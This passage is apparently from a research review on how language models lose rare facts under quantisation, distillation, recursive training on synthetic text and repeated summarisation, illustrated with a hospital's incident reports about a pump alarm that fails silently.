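They estimated how rare a fact was from the number of other models that could answer the question. Quantisation removed 43–51% of the facts that none of the other three models knew. Of the facts that all three knew, it removed 6–9% in three of the models and 19% in the smallest. Some of the facts that only one model seemed to know may have been lucky guesses, which any disturbance could undo. But among questions on which the models had been about equally confident, quantisation still removed 38–56% of the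 facts no other model knew, compared with 9–12% of those all three knew.

Perplexity was a poor guide to the size of these losses. One quantised version of Llama 3.2 3B had a perplexity of 8.84 and got 227 of the 777 questions wrong that the original had answered correctly. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu replaced the rounding error with random noise of the same overall size, perplexity was almost unchanged at 8.94, but the model got 506 of them wrong. The number of bits is not a reliable guide either. Many quantisation methods mix the activations before rounding, so that one unusually large value doesn't force coarse rounding on the rest. In Qwen3-4B at 4 bits, mixing them across a layer's full width instead of in blocks reduced the loss on trivia questions from 11.2 percentage points to 6.0.

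Quantisation also lowered reading scores, by 8–15% on questions about long documents and by at most 6% on questions about short passages. A batch of incident reports is more like a long document than a short passage.

In *ACE-Compression*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested compressed versions of models with up to 70 billion parameters. These generally kept more of their score on a test of academic subjects than on a test of detailed knowledge about characters. The gap was modest under quantisation and wider under pruning. This is weaker evidence about rarity, because the two tests may also differ in difficulty.

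### The dispute over obscure subjects

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, reached the opposite conclusion. They applied 11 pruning and quantisation methods, at various strengths, to three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They then sorted questions from two datasets by the popularity of the subject, using Wikipedia page views for PopQA and signals such as web traffic and ratings for Head-to-Tail. The compressed models still scored higher on popular subjects than on obscure ones, but they had usually lost a larger fraction of their original score on the popular subjects.

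| Result, out of 105 combinations of model and setting | PopQA | Head-to-Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure subjects kept a larger fraction of their original score than popular ones | 104 | 82 |
| Among questions the original model got right, popular subjects had the higher loss rate | 93 | 48 |

Wang and Bagci offer two explanations. The first is that Wu and colleagues measured the popularity of the subject, but survival depends on the frequency of the answer. In the capitals data, the frequency of the city predicted survival even among countries of similar frequency (correlations of 0.48–0.70), while the frequency of the country predicted almost nothing once the frequency of the city was held constant (−0.22 to 0.18). The answer to a question about an obscure village may be "France", which a damaged model can still easily produce.

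Their other explanation is that the fraction of the score kept mixes surviving knowledge with new lucky guesses. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly about popular subjects and 20 of 100 about obscure ones. Shrinking it removes half of the correct answers in each group, but the model also gets five new questions right in each by guessing common answers. Its scores are now 35 and 15, so it seems to have kept 58% of its knowledge of popular subjects and 75% of obscure ones, although it lost half of each.

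This second explanation can't account for the whole result. The bottom row of the table excludes new guesses by counting only questions that the original model got right. Popular subjects still did worse in 93 of the 105 PopQA combinations. The original model may also have guessed some of the obscure answers, which would have made them easy to keep. On Head-to-Tail, the same comparison was about even. Sorting PopQA's questions by the frequency of their answers would test the first explanation directly, but Wang and Bagci did not examine that data. Their account is plausible and fits the losses that Sathyanarayanan and Xu found, but the dispute is not settled.

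The disagreement matters less under mild quantisation. With three standard 4-bit methods, each popularity group in PopQA kept a share of its original score within 5.3 percentage points of the share kept overall. The total loss was larger than these differences between groups. After 4-bit quantisation with GPTQ, Llama 3.1 8B got 22% of the PopQA questions it had previously answered correctly wrong.

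If compression mainly removes knowledge whose answers are rare, it probably makes it even harder for the reviewer to identify the device from the fault, because the answer is a rare model number. Asking what the P-40's alarm does avoids that problem, but a model damaged by compression may drift towards the familiar answer that the alarm sounds.

The reviewer would probably not notice either error. In the same quantised Llama model, median confidence in the answers that became wrong after quantisation was between 0.50 and 0.60, depending on the subject's popularity. Wang and Bagci tested three warning signs that don't require knowing the right answers, such as a rise in perplexity, and none reliably predicted how much a model had lost. To find out, a hospital would have to ask the model about past accidents whose details the hospital already has on file.

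### What distillation does to rare facts

Distillation can help or hinder factual learning, depending on when developers use it. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, trained 1-billion-parameter students with teachers of up to 13 billion parameters. During pretraining, moderate distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall. During mid-training, a later stage that uses fewer and more carefully chosen texts, distillation still improved reasoning, but students recalled fewer facts than with ordinary training.

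The reason seems to be that students first learn the facts the teacher is most certain about. By the end of ordinary pretraining, a student had learned 67% of the facts in the teacher's most certain fifth and 5% of those in its least certain fifth. The teacher is therefore a poor guide to most of the facts left for mid-training. Suppose the text gives a pump's service number, to which the teacher assigns a probability of 20%. Ordinary training pushes the student's probability towards 100%, while pure distillation pushes it towards 20%. When He and colleagues gave the text and the teacher equal weight, the push towards the right answer on the least certain facts was about half as strong as in ordinary training.

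As a remedy, He and colleagues distil only on tokens where the teacher is confident and use ordinary training for the rest. This preserved about 97% of the factual recall from ordinary training, along with large gains in reasoning. Training the models further as chatbots also narrowed the gap between standard distillation and ordinary training, and sometimes reversed it with larger teachers. He and colleagues measured the teacher's uncertainty rather than how often facts appear, so the link to rarity is indirect, although teachers are presumably less certain about rare facts.

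A common way to save storage is to keep only the teacher's few most probable tokens at each position, which could affect rare facts more directly. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) points out that when the correct token is rare and outside this group, the student gets no signal towards it. If the teacher were the model in the earlier P-40 example, a student that learned only from its top three tokens would not learn "stops" from that sentence, even if the text contained the word. Sampling tokens at random according to the teacher's probabilities, as *Sparse Logit Sampling* proposes, would include "stops" some of the time.

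Student models can also learn a teacher's overconfidence. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined students that got worse after distillation and found that many of their errors on factual questions were made-up answers, stated confidently, where the student lacked the fact.

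## Do rare facts disappear when models train on other models' output?

If each model in a series trains only on text that the previous model wrote, rare facts disappear, usually before common ones. Developers are not known to train models this way. They keep old human text and add synthetic text (text written by a model), and experiments that combine the two find little general decline. But most of those experiments measured average error, which could stay low even if a model lost a fact that appears in only one web notice, such as the one about the pump.

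### How a fact drops out of a sample

Suppose a hospital wants to protect its patients' privacy, so it trains a model on its 10,000 incident reports, has the model write 10,000 synthetic ones and deletes the originals. Suppose also that the model is perfect, in the sense that it produces each kind of report exactly as often as the archive contained it. One original report mentioned the silent alarm, so each synthetic report has a 1 in 10,000 chance of mentioning it. In general, the chance that an item of frequency p is absent from all of n samples is

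(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1/10,000 and n at 10,000, this comes to about 37%, which is how often even a perfect model will lose a singleton by chance. If the archive had contained two reports of the fault, the chance would be 14%, and with ten reports it would be 0.005%.

If the hospital trains its next model only on the synthetic reports, and the fault isn't in them, that model can't learn it. The fault can return only if a model happens to invent it, which is very unlikely for a specific fault in one make of pump. If the fault is in the synthetic reports, it might appear once or three times, and that number sets its frequency in the next round. A fault that began with one report has a 63% chance of surviving one round, a 47% chance of surviving two and about a 14% chance of surviving 12. A fault that began with ten reports has a 77% chance of surviving 12 rounds.

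The expected number of reports about the fault stays at one throughout. The fault survives 12 rounds in one case in seven, so in those cases it appears about seven times on average. Sampling alone moves the frequencies of rare facts up and down at random, without a bias against them, but a fact whose count reaches zero can't come back.

### Church towers and jackrabbits

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made this problem famous under the name "model collapse". The paper distinguishes an early stage, in which a model loses information about rare events, from a late stage, in which its output barely resembles the original data. It shows that a series of perfect models like the hospital's must eventually produce a single item over and over. Real models add errors of their own, because they can't represent the data exactly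 and their training is imperfect.

The researchers tested this on OPT-125m, Meta's 125-million-parameter model. They trained it on a collection of Wikipedia articles and had it continue every 64-token passage with 64 tokens of its own. They then trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. The first model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a muddled account of church architecture. The ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round of training, performance fell only slightly.

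This experiment is weaker evidence about rare facts than its fame suggests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that perplexity on real text rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5–50% above the first model's. Perplexity is an average, so it doesn't show which facts the models lost. The experiment also generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so it probably favoured common material more than random sampling would have.

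### Twelve generations of Darwin

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured the loss of rare items directly. Le borrows from the study of cultural evolution, where researchers have long asked how a population loses rare skills when people learn mainly by copying. The share of rare items that survives from one generation of models to the next follows

qₜ₊₁ = φ + (1 − φ) σ (1 − u) qₜ

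Here qₜ is the share of rare items that generation t still holds. φ is the chance that fresh data, meaning new text from outside the loop, supplies a given item. σ is the chance that copying passes on an item the previous generation held, and u is the chance that the item has become false in the meantime. The share settles where gains balance losses:

q* = φ / (1 − (1 − φ) σ (1 − u))

Without fresh data, φ is zero, and the long-run share of rare items that models hold, q*, is also zero unless copying is perfect and no facts change. If fresh text supplies 15% of the rare items each generation, copying passes on 82% of those the previous generation held, and no items become false, the share settles at about 49%.

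Le first used word trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. These crude models work by counting, so Le could track exactly which words remained. The first model trained on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Each later model trained on the same amount of text, drawn from the previous model's output, fresh passages of the book, or both. Le counted words as rare if they were outside the 1,000 most common. The table shows results after 12 generations, averaged over five runs.

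| Training text for each generation | Rare words remaining, relative to the start | Rare words in the fresh text alone | Perplexity on human text, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 20% | none | 7.7 times |
| 10% fresh | 49% | 15% | 2.8 times |
| 30% fresh | 75% | 40% | 1.6 times |
| 50% fresh | 86% | 60% | 1.3 times |
| All past text kept | 100% | not measured | 1.3 times |

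A little fresh text preserves many rare words because more is added in every generation. With a 10% share of fresh text, each batch contains only 15% of the rare words, but copying carries over many of the words from earlier batches. Le could predict the share of rare words these models would keep to within three percentage points, using only word frequencies and chance. For a model this simple, sampling causes almost all of the loss. Results for Melville's *Moby-Dick* were similar.

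These figures describe words in the training text, and a word can remain after the fact it helped express is lost. One sentence from the twelfth generation reads "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept". It still contains "inheritable" and "hybrids" but no longer conveys Darwin's point about them. The 20% figure therefore probably overstates how much knowledge survived.

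### What pretrained weights hold in reserve

Le also ran the experiment with OPT-125m on Wikipedia text. After ten generations of training on purely synthetic text, 59% of the rare words remained, compared with the 33% expected from chance alone. This is probably because every generation started again from Meta's original weights, which already held many rare words from pretraining. A model can therefore produce a rare word even if it was missing from the previous generation's text.

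This reserve can't contain anything that happened after pretraining. Le tested newer material with 20,700 computer science abstracts, all written after OPT's training data, and made 30% of each generation's text fresh. Late in the series, the models needed about 0.7 more bits to predict each rare word, and 0.3 more to predict each common word, than models trained only on fresh text. When each generation continued from the previous generation's weights instead of Meta's, the gap for rare words was 1.2 bits and still rising.

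In a third experiment, on factual recall, Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities. The text mentioned some people hundreds of times and others about once. When each generation restarted from Meta's weights and trained on text that was 30% fresh, the models named the right city for 19% of people, compared with 55% for models trained only on fresh text. Models that started from the previous generation's weights did better this time, at 65%, because each generation added new facts to those already learned.

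Models that inherited weights also kept facts that were no longer true. When each person had a 40% chance of moving between generations, the inheriting models gave an old address for 21% of people, compared with 8% for the restarted models. A safety reviewer could run into the same problem if a software update silences an alarm, because many documents would say the alarm sounds and perhaps only one notice would say it no longer does.

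### Filters that prefer likely text

Developers usually filter synthetic text before training on it, and some filters make rare facts disappear faster. A filter that relies on likelihood scores can't reliably separate rare truths from mistakes, which is also a problem when filtering ordinary training data.

Le had each trigram model generate twice as much text as needed and kept the half that scored best. When the score was the text's likelihood under a separate model, trained on other sentences from Darwin, only 2% of the rare words remained after 12 generations. Keeping a random half left 20%, the same as no filter. With OPT-125m, keeping the half to which the model itself assigned the highest likelihood left 5%, against 57% for a random half. A filter that favoured rare words kept 56% of them in the trigram series, but perplexity rose 12-fold because the filter also kept the errors around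 them.

Keeping all the old data doesn't necessarily make up for a bad filter. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) consider institutions such as hospitals and banks, which can't pool their records and so check synthetic data against their own. They prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that always selecting the samples closest to one local ideal eventually reduces variety to zero, even if the institution never deletes anything. For example, a hospital that had never had a silent alarm would tend to discard synthetic reports of one as unrealistic. The researchers propose building a shared reference from several institutions without exchanging raw records, which reduced the loss of variety in their tests.

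A filter needs information about the world, which resemblance to existing text doesn't provide. For example, someone could check a synthetic report of a pump's silent alarm against the original report or the pump. Le expects such filters to preserve rare knowledge but did not test one.

### The case that collapse is avoidable

The most alarming results come from experiments in which synthetic text replaces all earlier training data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with adding synthetic text to the earlier data. They trained successive generations of small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on simple children's stories. Loss on the original stories rose with each generation when new text replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when they added it to the old.

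They also proved a result for linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to noisy data. If the first model's error is c, the error after n generations is

replacing: c × n

accumulating: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 12 generations, the error is 12c with replacement and less than 1.6c with accumulation. Accumulation adds less error because the ith batch makes up only 1/i of the data. Its noise therefore shifts the model 1/i as much as it would with replacement, and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error.

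The limit doesn't hold for every kind of model. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that a broad class of models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. But it constructs other models that collapse arbitrarily quickly even when data accumulate.

Schaeffer and colleagues go further and argue that the popular fear of model collapse is based on confusion. In 28 papers they found eight definitions of the term, including any rise in average error, unlimited growth in average error, loss of variety and the disappearance of rare data, so researchers could look at the same graph and disagree about whether a model had collapsed. Schaeffer and colleagues also call the replacement experiments highly unrealistic, because nobody discards all existing internet data after training a model. The new title of the 2026 version of *Position*, for the machine learning conference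 ICML, states that the definitions and assumptions "distract from real world threats".

They calculate that, in the perfect-model case, the number of generations before collapse, when only one item is left, grows in proportion to the size of the dataset and its variety. With a quadrillion tokens of human text, they estimate that developers could train trillions of models before noticing the collapse. But singletons can vanish much sooner. A fact that the model is expected to state once in a quadrillion tokens has the same 37% chance of vanishing in the first round as the pump fault had in 10,000 reports.

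### Does a low average error protect rare facts?

Rare facts barely affect a model's average error, so that average can stay stable while rare facts disappear. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish the average error on all data from the average error on rare data. They forecast that average error will not grow out of control but that models will lose some rare data, although they can't tell how much or how fast. They add that researchers had not yet connected this kind of loss to how data accumulate.

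Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw a hint that rare features disappear when they trained a series of image generators on photographs of faces. Error grew far more slowly when they added generated images to the earlier data than when they replaced it. With the accumulated data, the faces still varied in major ways such as gender, but the generators seemed to have stopped producing glasses and other accessories.

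In Le's experiment, by contrast, accumulation kept every rare word because the original text stayed in the pool. The warning is therefore still in the training data, but a model still has to learn it. After 12 batches of synthetic text, each as large as the original, the original makes up one-thirteenth of the pool. If the synthetic text repeats the warning less often than the original did, the warning's share of the pool falls. Gu and colleagues found that small models can fail to learn facts whose share is too low, however many times they appear. But as long as the original text remains, the next model can still learn a fact that the previous one missed.

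### One real example per generation

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), a more recent paper, describes what sounds like an easy cure for collapse in exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve. It shows that such a model always collapses if it trains only on its own output by maximum likelihood, the usual method. Adding a single outside data point in each generation can prevent this, even if the model produces millions of its own. A version appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in May 2026. Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* reported that one human-made data point was enough to avoid collapse, and that collapse has not happened in any deployed system.

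The result concerns total collapse, in which a model gets permanently stuck. It doesn't show that rare items survive. Take the simplest case, a model with one parameter, x, the share of reports that mention the silent alarm. If the true share is p and one real report arrives per generation, their general formula implies that, over the long run, the values of x have a density proportional to

x²ᵖ⁻¹ (1 − x)¹⁻²ᵖ

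The average of x is exactly p. But if p is 1 in 1,000, x is below one in a million about 97% of the time, and only rare periods when the fault is much too common bring the average up to p. The fault is usually this rare because the one real report mentions it only once in 1,000 generations on average. The hospital would need about 3,000 real reports per generation to have a 95% chance of including the fault each time.

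Jangjoo and colleagues caution that large neural networks operate under very different conditions from their models. Their remedy also depends on the model. For some models, an outside data point works but another common remedy, a prior assumption about the parameters, fails.

### When the category survives and its contents don't

Monitoring training data by counting the documents in each category can miss this kind of loss, as Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) show in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*. They trained image generators on small pictures of clothing and accessories, mixing real pictures with the previous generator's output and adding random distortion between rounds. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags. But the most *typical* bags had fallen to 57% of their original share.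 The distortion had pushed pictures of other items into the bag category and scattered the typical bags away from its centre.

The equivalent in a hospital archive would be for the number of reports labelled "alarm fault" to stay the same while those about low batteries disappear. This is only an analogy, since the experiments used images and simple two-dimensional data.

Zhang and colleagues mainly aimed to predict such losses without running the whole series. They trained many single generations on different numbers of rare examples, measured how each number affected the output, and combined the results with the exact probabilities of drawing each number. They counted a series as a failure if the core of the rare group fell below half its true share after six rounds. For nine of ten types of generator, the predicted failure rate was off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. It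 was off by 16 points for the tenth, whose behaviour kept changing from one generation to the next. A developer could in principle do something similar with text, but would first have to decide which rare facts to count.

### How developers use synthetic text now

Developers mostly use models to rewrite real documents or to add material that the web lacks, such as worked reasoning. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that many recent major models rely on some form of rewriting, and that leading laboratories build synthetic datasets with their strongest models but don't publish them. Outsiders therefore can't check what the rewriting leaves out. But this is very different from training only on other models' output, because each rewritten passage is based on a real document.

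*It's All Training* also tests training without any web text. Its dataset, SYNTH, contains almost 80 billion tokens, nearly all generated by models from about 58,700 Wikipedia articles. The method produces about 100 questions and answers from each chosen passage. This could help preserve rare facts, because a detail that Wikipedia states once may appear in the training data many times in different words, and models tend to retain paraphrased facts longer than facts repeated word for word.

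Facts outside the chosen passages don't benefit from this. SYNTH uses every section of the 10,000 articles that Wikipedia's editors rank as most important, but only the opening summary of the next 40,000. The rest of the text in those 40,000 articles never enters the training data.

The effect appears when the largest SYNTH model, with 13 billion parameters, describes subjects from Wikipedia. It declined to describe about 20% of the subjects its source articles covered and 67% of those they didn't. When it did answer, 82% of its checkable claims were correct for covered subjects and 62% for the others. A comparable model trained on web text declined only 7% of the subjects outside SYNTH's source articles, and 81% of its checkable claims about them were correct. The web text evidently covered subjects that the people who chose the articles left out.

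The refusals count in SYNTH's favour. About a fifth of its training questions called for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, and the model apparently learned from them to decline questions it couldn't answer.

The same method can add specialist knowledge. When the developers applied it to about 93 million tokens of telecommunications articles and technical standards, a 600-million-parameter model's score for factual accuracy on those standards rose from 21.5% to 38.8%. An archive of incident reports could presumably be used the same way, with every report rewritten many times, including the one about the battery.

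### Incident archives that models help to write

None of these studies examined incident reports, so we can only infer how their results apply to an archive. The case most like the ones they tested is the hospital that deletes its reports and keeps synthetic ones. It would lose many of the facts that appear in only one report in the first round, and filtering for realistic-looking reports would probably increase the loss.

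More often, staff might use a model to draft or summarise reports of real incidents. These incidents still provide new information, because pumps fail regardless of what any model has learned, but only if the reports record the unusual details. Suppose one incident in 10,000 involves the silent alarm, and a regulator receives 10,000 reports a year. If every report records what the staff saw, the chance that at least one mentions the fault that year is 63%. If drafting with a model removes the fault from nine in ten of the reports that would have mentioned it, the chance falls to about 10%. The nine-in-ten figure is invented for illustration, and how often models omit such details is a separate question.

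If the regulator keeps the staff's original notes, it can still search them and train a later model on them. If it keeps only the summaries, both people and models lose any detail the summaries omitted.

People might also stop producing new information. Le models a population in which each person can either investigate a question, at a cost, or ask a model that learns from what people write. When the model is accurate, more people ask it and fewer investigate, so its accuracy falls until the two options are equally worthwhile. If investigating costs 30% of the value of a right answer, accuracy settles at 70%, and people end up no better off than if the model didn't exist. If they can check the model's answers for 5% of that value, and investigate when an answer is wrong, accuracy settles at about 93%.

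Le has not tested this with real people, and it assumes they can tell which option serves them better. That may hold for everyday questions, where a wrong answer soon causes trouble. But a reviewer whose model reports no earlier case of a silent alarm might not discover the mistake until another patient is harmed.

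## Does a model report the one rare warning in the documents it reads?

A model can usually find a rare fact in its prompt when asked about it, but it often leaves the same fact out of a summary. The hospital reviewer who asks for a list of hazards from a batch of incident reports is relying on a summary. The model needs no stored knowledge of the pump's silent alarm, but it has to find the sentence in the reports, rate it important enough to mention and include it in the list. If any step fails, the list will leave out the pump, and the reviewer won't be able to tell which one it was.

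### Finding the sentence

Models are very good at looking up a fact when asked for it specifically. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, filled the prompt of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with invented drug measurements, such as how strongly compound DRG-0042 binds to target TGT-017, and asked for particular values. With 7,000 measurements, which nearly filled its 200,000-token limit, the model got every answer right. It did equally well on 1,000 easily confused measurements, many of which differed only in a gene's mutation.

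Each measurement appeared once in the prompt, and the model could not have learned it beforehand. One appearance in the prompt is therefore enough for reliable lookup, at least with facts as clear-cut as these, although a model may be unable to recall a fact that appeared only once in its training data.

Connecting two facts was much harder. With 500 measurements in the prompt, Zahn and Chana asked 19 questions that required working out which drug was meant and then finding its value. Accuracy was 31.6%. A reviewer may also need to connect facts, such as a description in one report of a pump alarm that runs on the main battery and a record in another that the main battery was flat.

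### Rare items in long case files

Choosing what to mention is a different skill from looking things up, and summarizing legal cases tests it well. In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) gave 12 leading models the documents from 100 civil rights lawsuits, with files of about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. Legal experts had already summarized each case, a task that takes them one to four hours. The researchers compared the models' summaries with the experts' on a checklist of 26 kinds of information, such as the filing date, the parties and the terms of any settlement. The models' prompts included the checklist's definitions.

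Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but it included only 55.3% of the checklist facts in the experts' summaries. Of the checklist facts it included, 66.6% matched the experts'. For ten of the 12 models, the second figure was at least ten points higher than the first, so they left out facts more often than they included wrong or unwanted ones.

The models mostly omitted rare items. The middle column of this table shows how closely the five best models' summaries agreed with the experts' on some kinds of information. The last column shows how many more of the experts' facts appeared when a model worked through the documents in pieces.

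| Kind of information | Agreement with experts (0 to 1) | Gain from working in pieces (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case details | above 0.6 | 13.9 |
| Judge | above 0.6 | 20.1 |
| Factual background | about 0.4–0.5 | 34.6 |
| Court decrees | about 0.4–0.5 | 30.4 |
| Related cases | below 0.2 | 45.9 |
| Settlements | below 0.2 | 36.6 |
| Monitoring | below 0.2 | 20.9 |

Settlement terms appeared in eight of the 100 cases and monitoring in 15. A settlement may also come up just once or twice in a case file, near the end, whereas the parties' names recur throughout. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 on filing dates and 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 on the three settlement items.

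Besides being rarer than a filing date, a settlement has several terms instead of a single value, and models did worse on items with several parts even when those items were common. The scores for settlements also rest on very few cases. The models date from 2025, so current ones may do better. Still, the reviewer should worry about this pattern, because the models mostly left settlements out even though the prompt indicated that settlements mattered.

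To work in pieces, a model reads 16,000 tokens at a time, in order, and updates a running list of answers. It goes through the whole file once for each checklist item, looking only for settlement terms, for example, and then only for related cases. On average, the model found 28.2 percentage points more of the experts' facts this way, a relative gain of 60%, which implies a rise from about 47% to about 75%. The comparison was with the five best commercial models, although Dou and colleagues tested reading in pieces only on models with no more than 32 billion parameters.

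The gain can't all come from reading in smaller pieces, because the method also had the model look for one thing at a time and didn't require its answers to fit into a readable summary. The method also let in more false entries, because a mistake in an early piece tended to stay on the list. On a score that counts both missing and false entries, the best model reading in pieces got 38.8, while GPT-4.1 got 46.9 by reading the whole file at once for each item. A reviewer may still prefer the longer list, since it is easier to strike out a false entry than to notice a missing one.

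But a checklist helps only with hazards that somebody thought to put on it. A hospital's list might include falls, medication errors and delayed treatment, but not alarms that fail silently. Dou and colleagues found that 78% of the experts' summaries contained facts outside the study's 26 categories, which is where an unforeseen warning would fall. On those facts, GPT-4.1 agreed most with the experts, scoring 17.3 out of 100. GPT-5 scored 16.7, and the other ten models scored 10.5 or less. Some of the disagreement is probably a matter of taste, since two experts would not pick exactly the same extra facts either, but the scores are still low.

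### Summaries of summaries

A warning may have to survive several summaries. When a long working session fills the prompt, many systems replace the earlier text with a summary. Later, they replace that summary and the text that followed it with a new summary.

Zahn and Chana simulated this with an 88-turn conversation about a software project. It contained 20 requirements that each came up once and departed from usual practice. For instance, the program had to retry a failed operation seven times rather than the usual three, and it could not use Redis, a popular database that the client had banned after an incident. After one round of summarising, the model still had 91% of the requirements. After two rounds it had 62%, and after three, 46%.

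If every round had kept 91%, about 75% would have remained at the end. But the second round lost about a third of the remaining requirements, and the third lost about a quarter. The text also got shorter each round, from a ninth of the original length to a seventeenth and then a thirty-first, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from repeated summarising and how much came from the shorter length.

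The model kept working with full confidence and followed the usual practice wherever it had lost a requirement. But when another of Zahn and Chana's tests asked directly about measurements that a summary had dropped, it replied that it didn't have the information and never made up a value. A direct question reveals the gap, but people rarely ask about a requirement they assume the model still has.

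Similarly, a model that continues from a summary that omits the sentence about the silent alarm will probably act as if the alarm sounds.

Zahn and Chana recommend storing each important fact as a separate record outside the prompt. This unsurprisingly kept all 20 requirements, because no summary replaced them. The method also requires a person or a model to recognise a requirement as important when it first comes up.

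### Lost caveats and minority views

A summary can keep the main facts and still mislead by dropping a qualification. For example, "the alarm passed its tests" is a fair but dangerous summary of a report that adds "except when the battery was low".

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, measured this kind of loss in finance. They took 300 sections of quarterly filings in which large American companies discuss their results, and had GPT-5.4-mini cut each to about 4% of its length. Two other models read either the original or the summary and judged whether the outlook was good, bad or neutral. Reading the summary instead of the original changed the judgement for 31.5% of the filings. Reading the original a second time changed it for only 7.0%, so most of the changes were not random.

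Caveats, comparisons and other context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but 9% of the facts in the summaries. To test whether this mattered, Lee and colleagues took summaries that had changed a judgement and added back some of the missing facts. Adding context restored the original judgement in 37% of cases, compared with 16–19% for the same number of random or routine facts. The missing context therefore accounts for some of the changed judgements, but fewer than half.

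The readers in this study were models, but summaries affect people's decisions too. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes a study in which people said they would buy a product 84% of the time after reading positive AI summaries of its reviews, compared with 52% after reading the reviews themselves.

AI summaries of scientific papers lose qualifications in a similar way. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found that the summaries were much more likely to overgeneralise results than the papers' own authors or expert reviewers, according to Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries ‘exaggerate findings’, study warns* (2025). For example, a summary might present a finding about one group of patients as true of patients in general. The newest models at the time overgeneralised the most.

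Minority views are at risk for a related reason. Lee and colleagues cite Lei and colleagues (2024), who found that summaries of opinions can amplify the majority's view and weaken the minority's. They also cite Aghaebe and colleagues (2026), who found that models may settle a disagreement while they write, which suppresses the minority's account. Suppose nine nurses report that an alarm sounded and one reports that it didn't. A summary that says "staff heard the alarm" agrees with nearly all of the evidence. An investigator would still want to know about the tenth nurse's report, even though it may well be wrong, because that nurse might have been using the one pump with a low battery.

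### A car crash without the crash

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) had AI models summarise animations of a car hitting a pedestrian, and most of the summaries left out the collision. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised two 25-second clips five times, and 19 of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit anyone. On average, the summaries also left out 51.6% of the central details. The prompt asked for at least 300 words, so the models had room to mention the collision.

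This result is limited evidence about how models read documents. One summary stated that the pedestrian did not enter the road, which suggests that the model failed to make out what happened in the video rather than judging the collision unimportant. A written incident report would at least describe the collision in words. The test also used only two very similar clips and one prompt, so the 95% figure shouldn't be taken as a general omission rate, even for video.

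The second half of the study tested the memories of 331 participants. Each watched one of the clips, in which the car approached either a stop sign or a yield sign. One or two days later, they read a summary and answered questions about what they had seen. Those who read an accurate summary identified the sign correctly 83.6% of the time. Those whose summary named the wrong sign were right 44.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing between the two. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), it made no difference whether participants believed an AI or a person had written the summary.

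The researchers had edited the misleading summaries to put in the wrong sign. They showed that an inserted error can change a witness's memory, but they didn't test whether an omission can. The result still matters for incident reports that a model drafts, because the nurse who reads the draft may be the only witness, and the nurse's memory may be the only check on the draft.

### Detecting what a summary leaves out

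Omissions are harder to check for than invented claims. A checker can find invented claims by looking in the source for support for each claim in the summary. To find an omission, the checker has to read the source, decide what matters, and see whether the summary includes it.

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes an omission detector that learns what matters from summaries clinicians wrote in the past. The paper cites a review of 147 AI summaries of patient records in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only five invented statements.

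Lin and colleagues collected the records of 5,000 hospital admissions, each with a clinician's summary of the stay. GPT-5-mini labelled each of the 2.9 million sentences in the records by whether the clinician's summary reflected it. A much smaller model then learned to predict those labels. To check an AI-written summary for a new patient, OmitEHR uses the small model to rank every sentence in the record by how likely a clinician would be to include it. A language model checks the top 100 against the summary, and OmitEHR flags any that the summary doesn't cover. Checking a summary costs between 3 and 13 cents.

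The ranking's AUROC is the probability that it places a randomly chosen sentence that belongs in the summary above a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. OmitEHR scored 0.828, while GPT-5-mini scored 0.806 when it judged the importance of each sentence directly. This gap is small, and the labels agreed only moderately with clinicians' labels.

The two methods differed more clearly in a blinded test, in which two clinicians examined the ten omissions that each method ranked highest for each of 25 AI-written summaries.

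| Flagged omissions that clinicians confirmed | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of two clinicians | 56.4% | 33.2% |
| Both clinicians | 28.4% | 6.8% |

These percentages show how often a flag is right. The detection rate is unknown because nobody read the full records to count the omissions. The ranking results suggest that OmitEHR could miss many of them. On average, the top 100 sentences included only 52% of the sentences labeled as belonging in the summary, and OmitEHR never checks a sentence that ranks lower.

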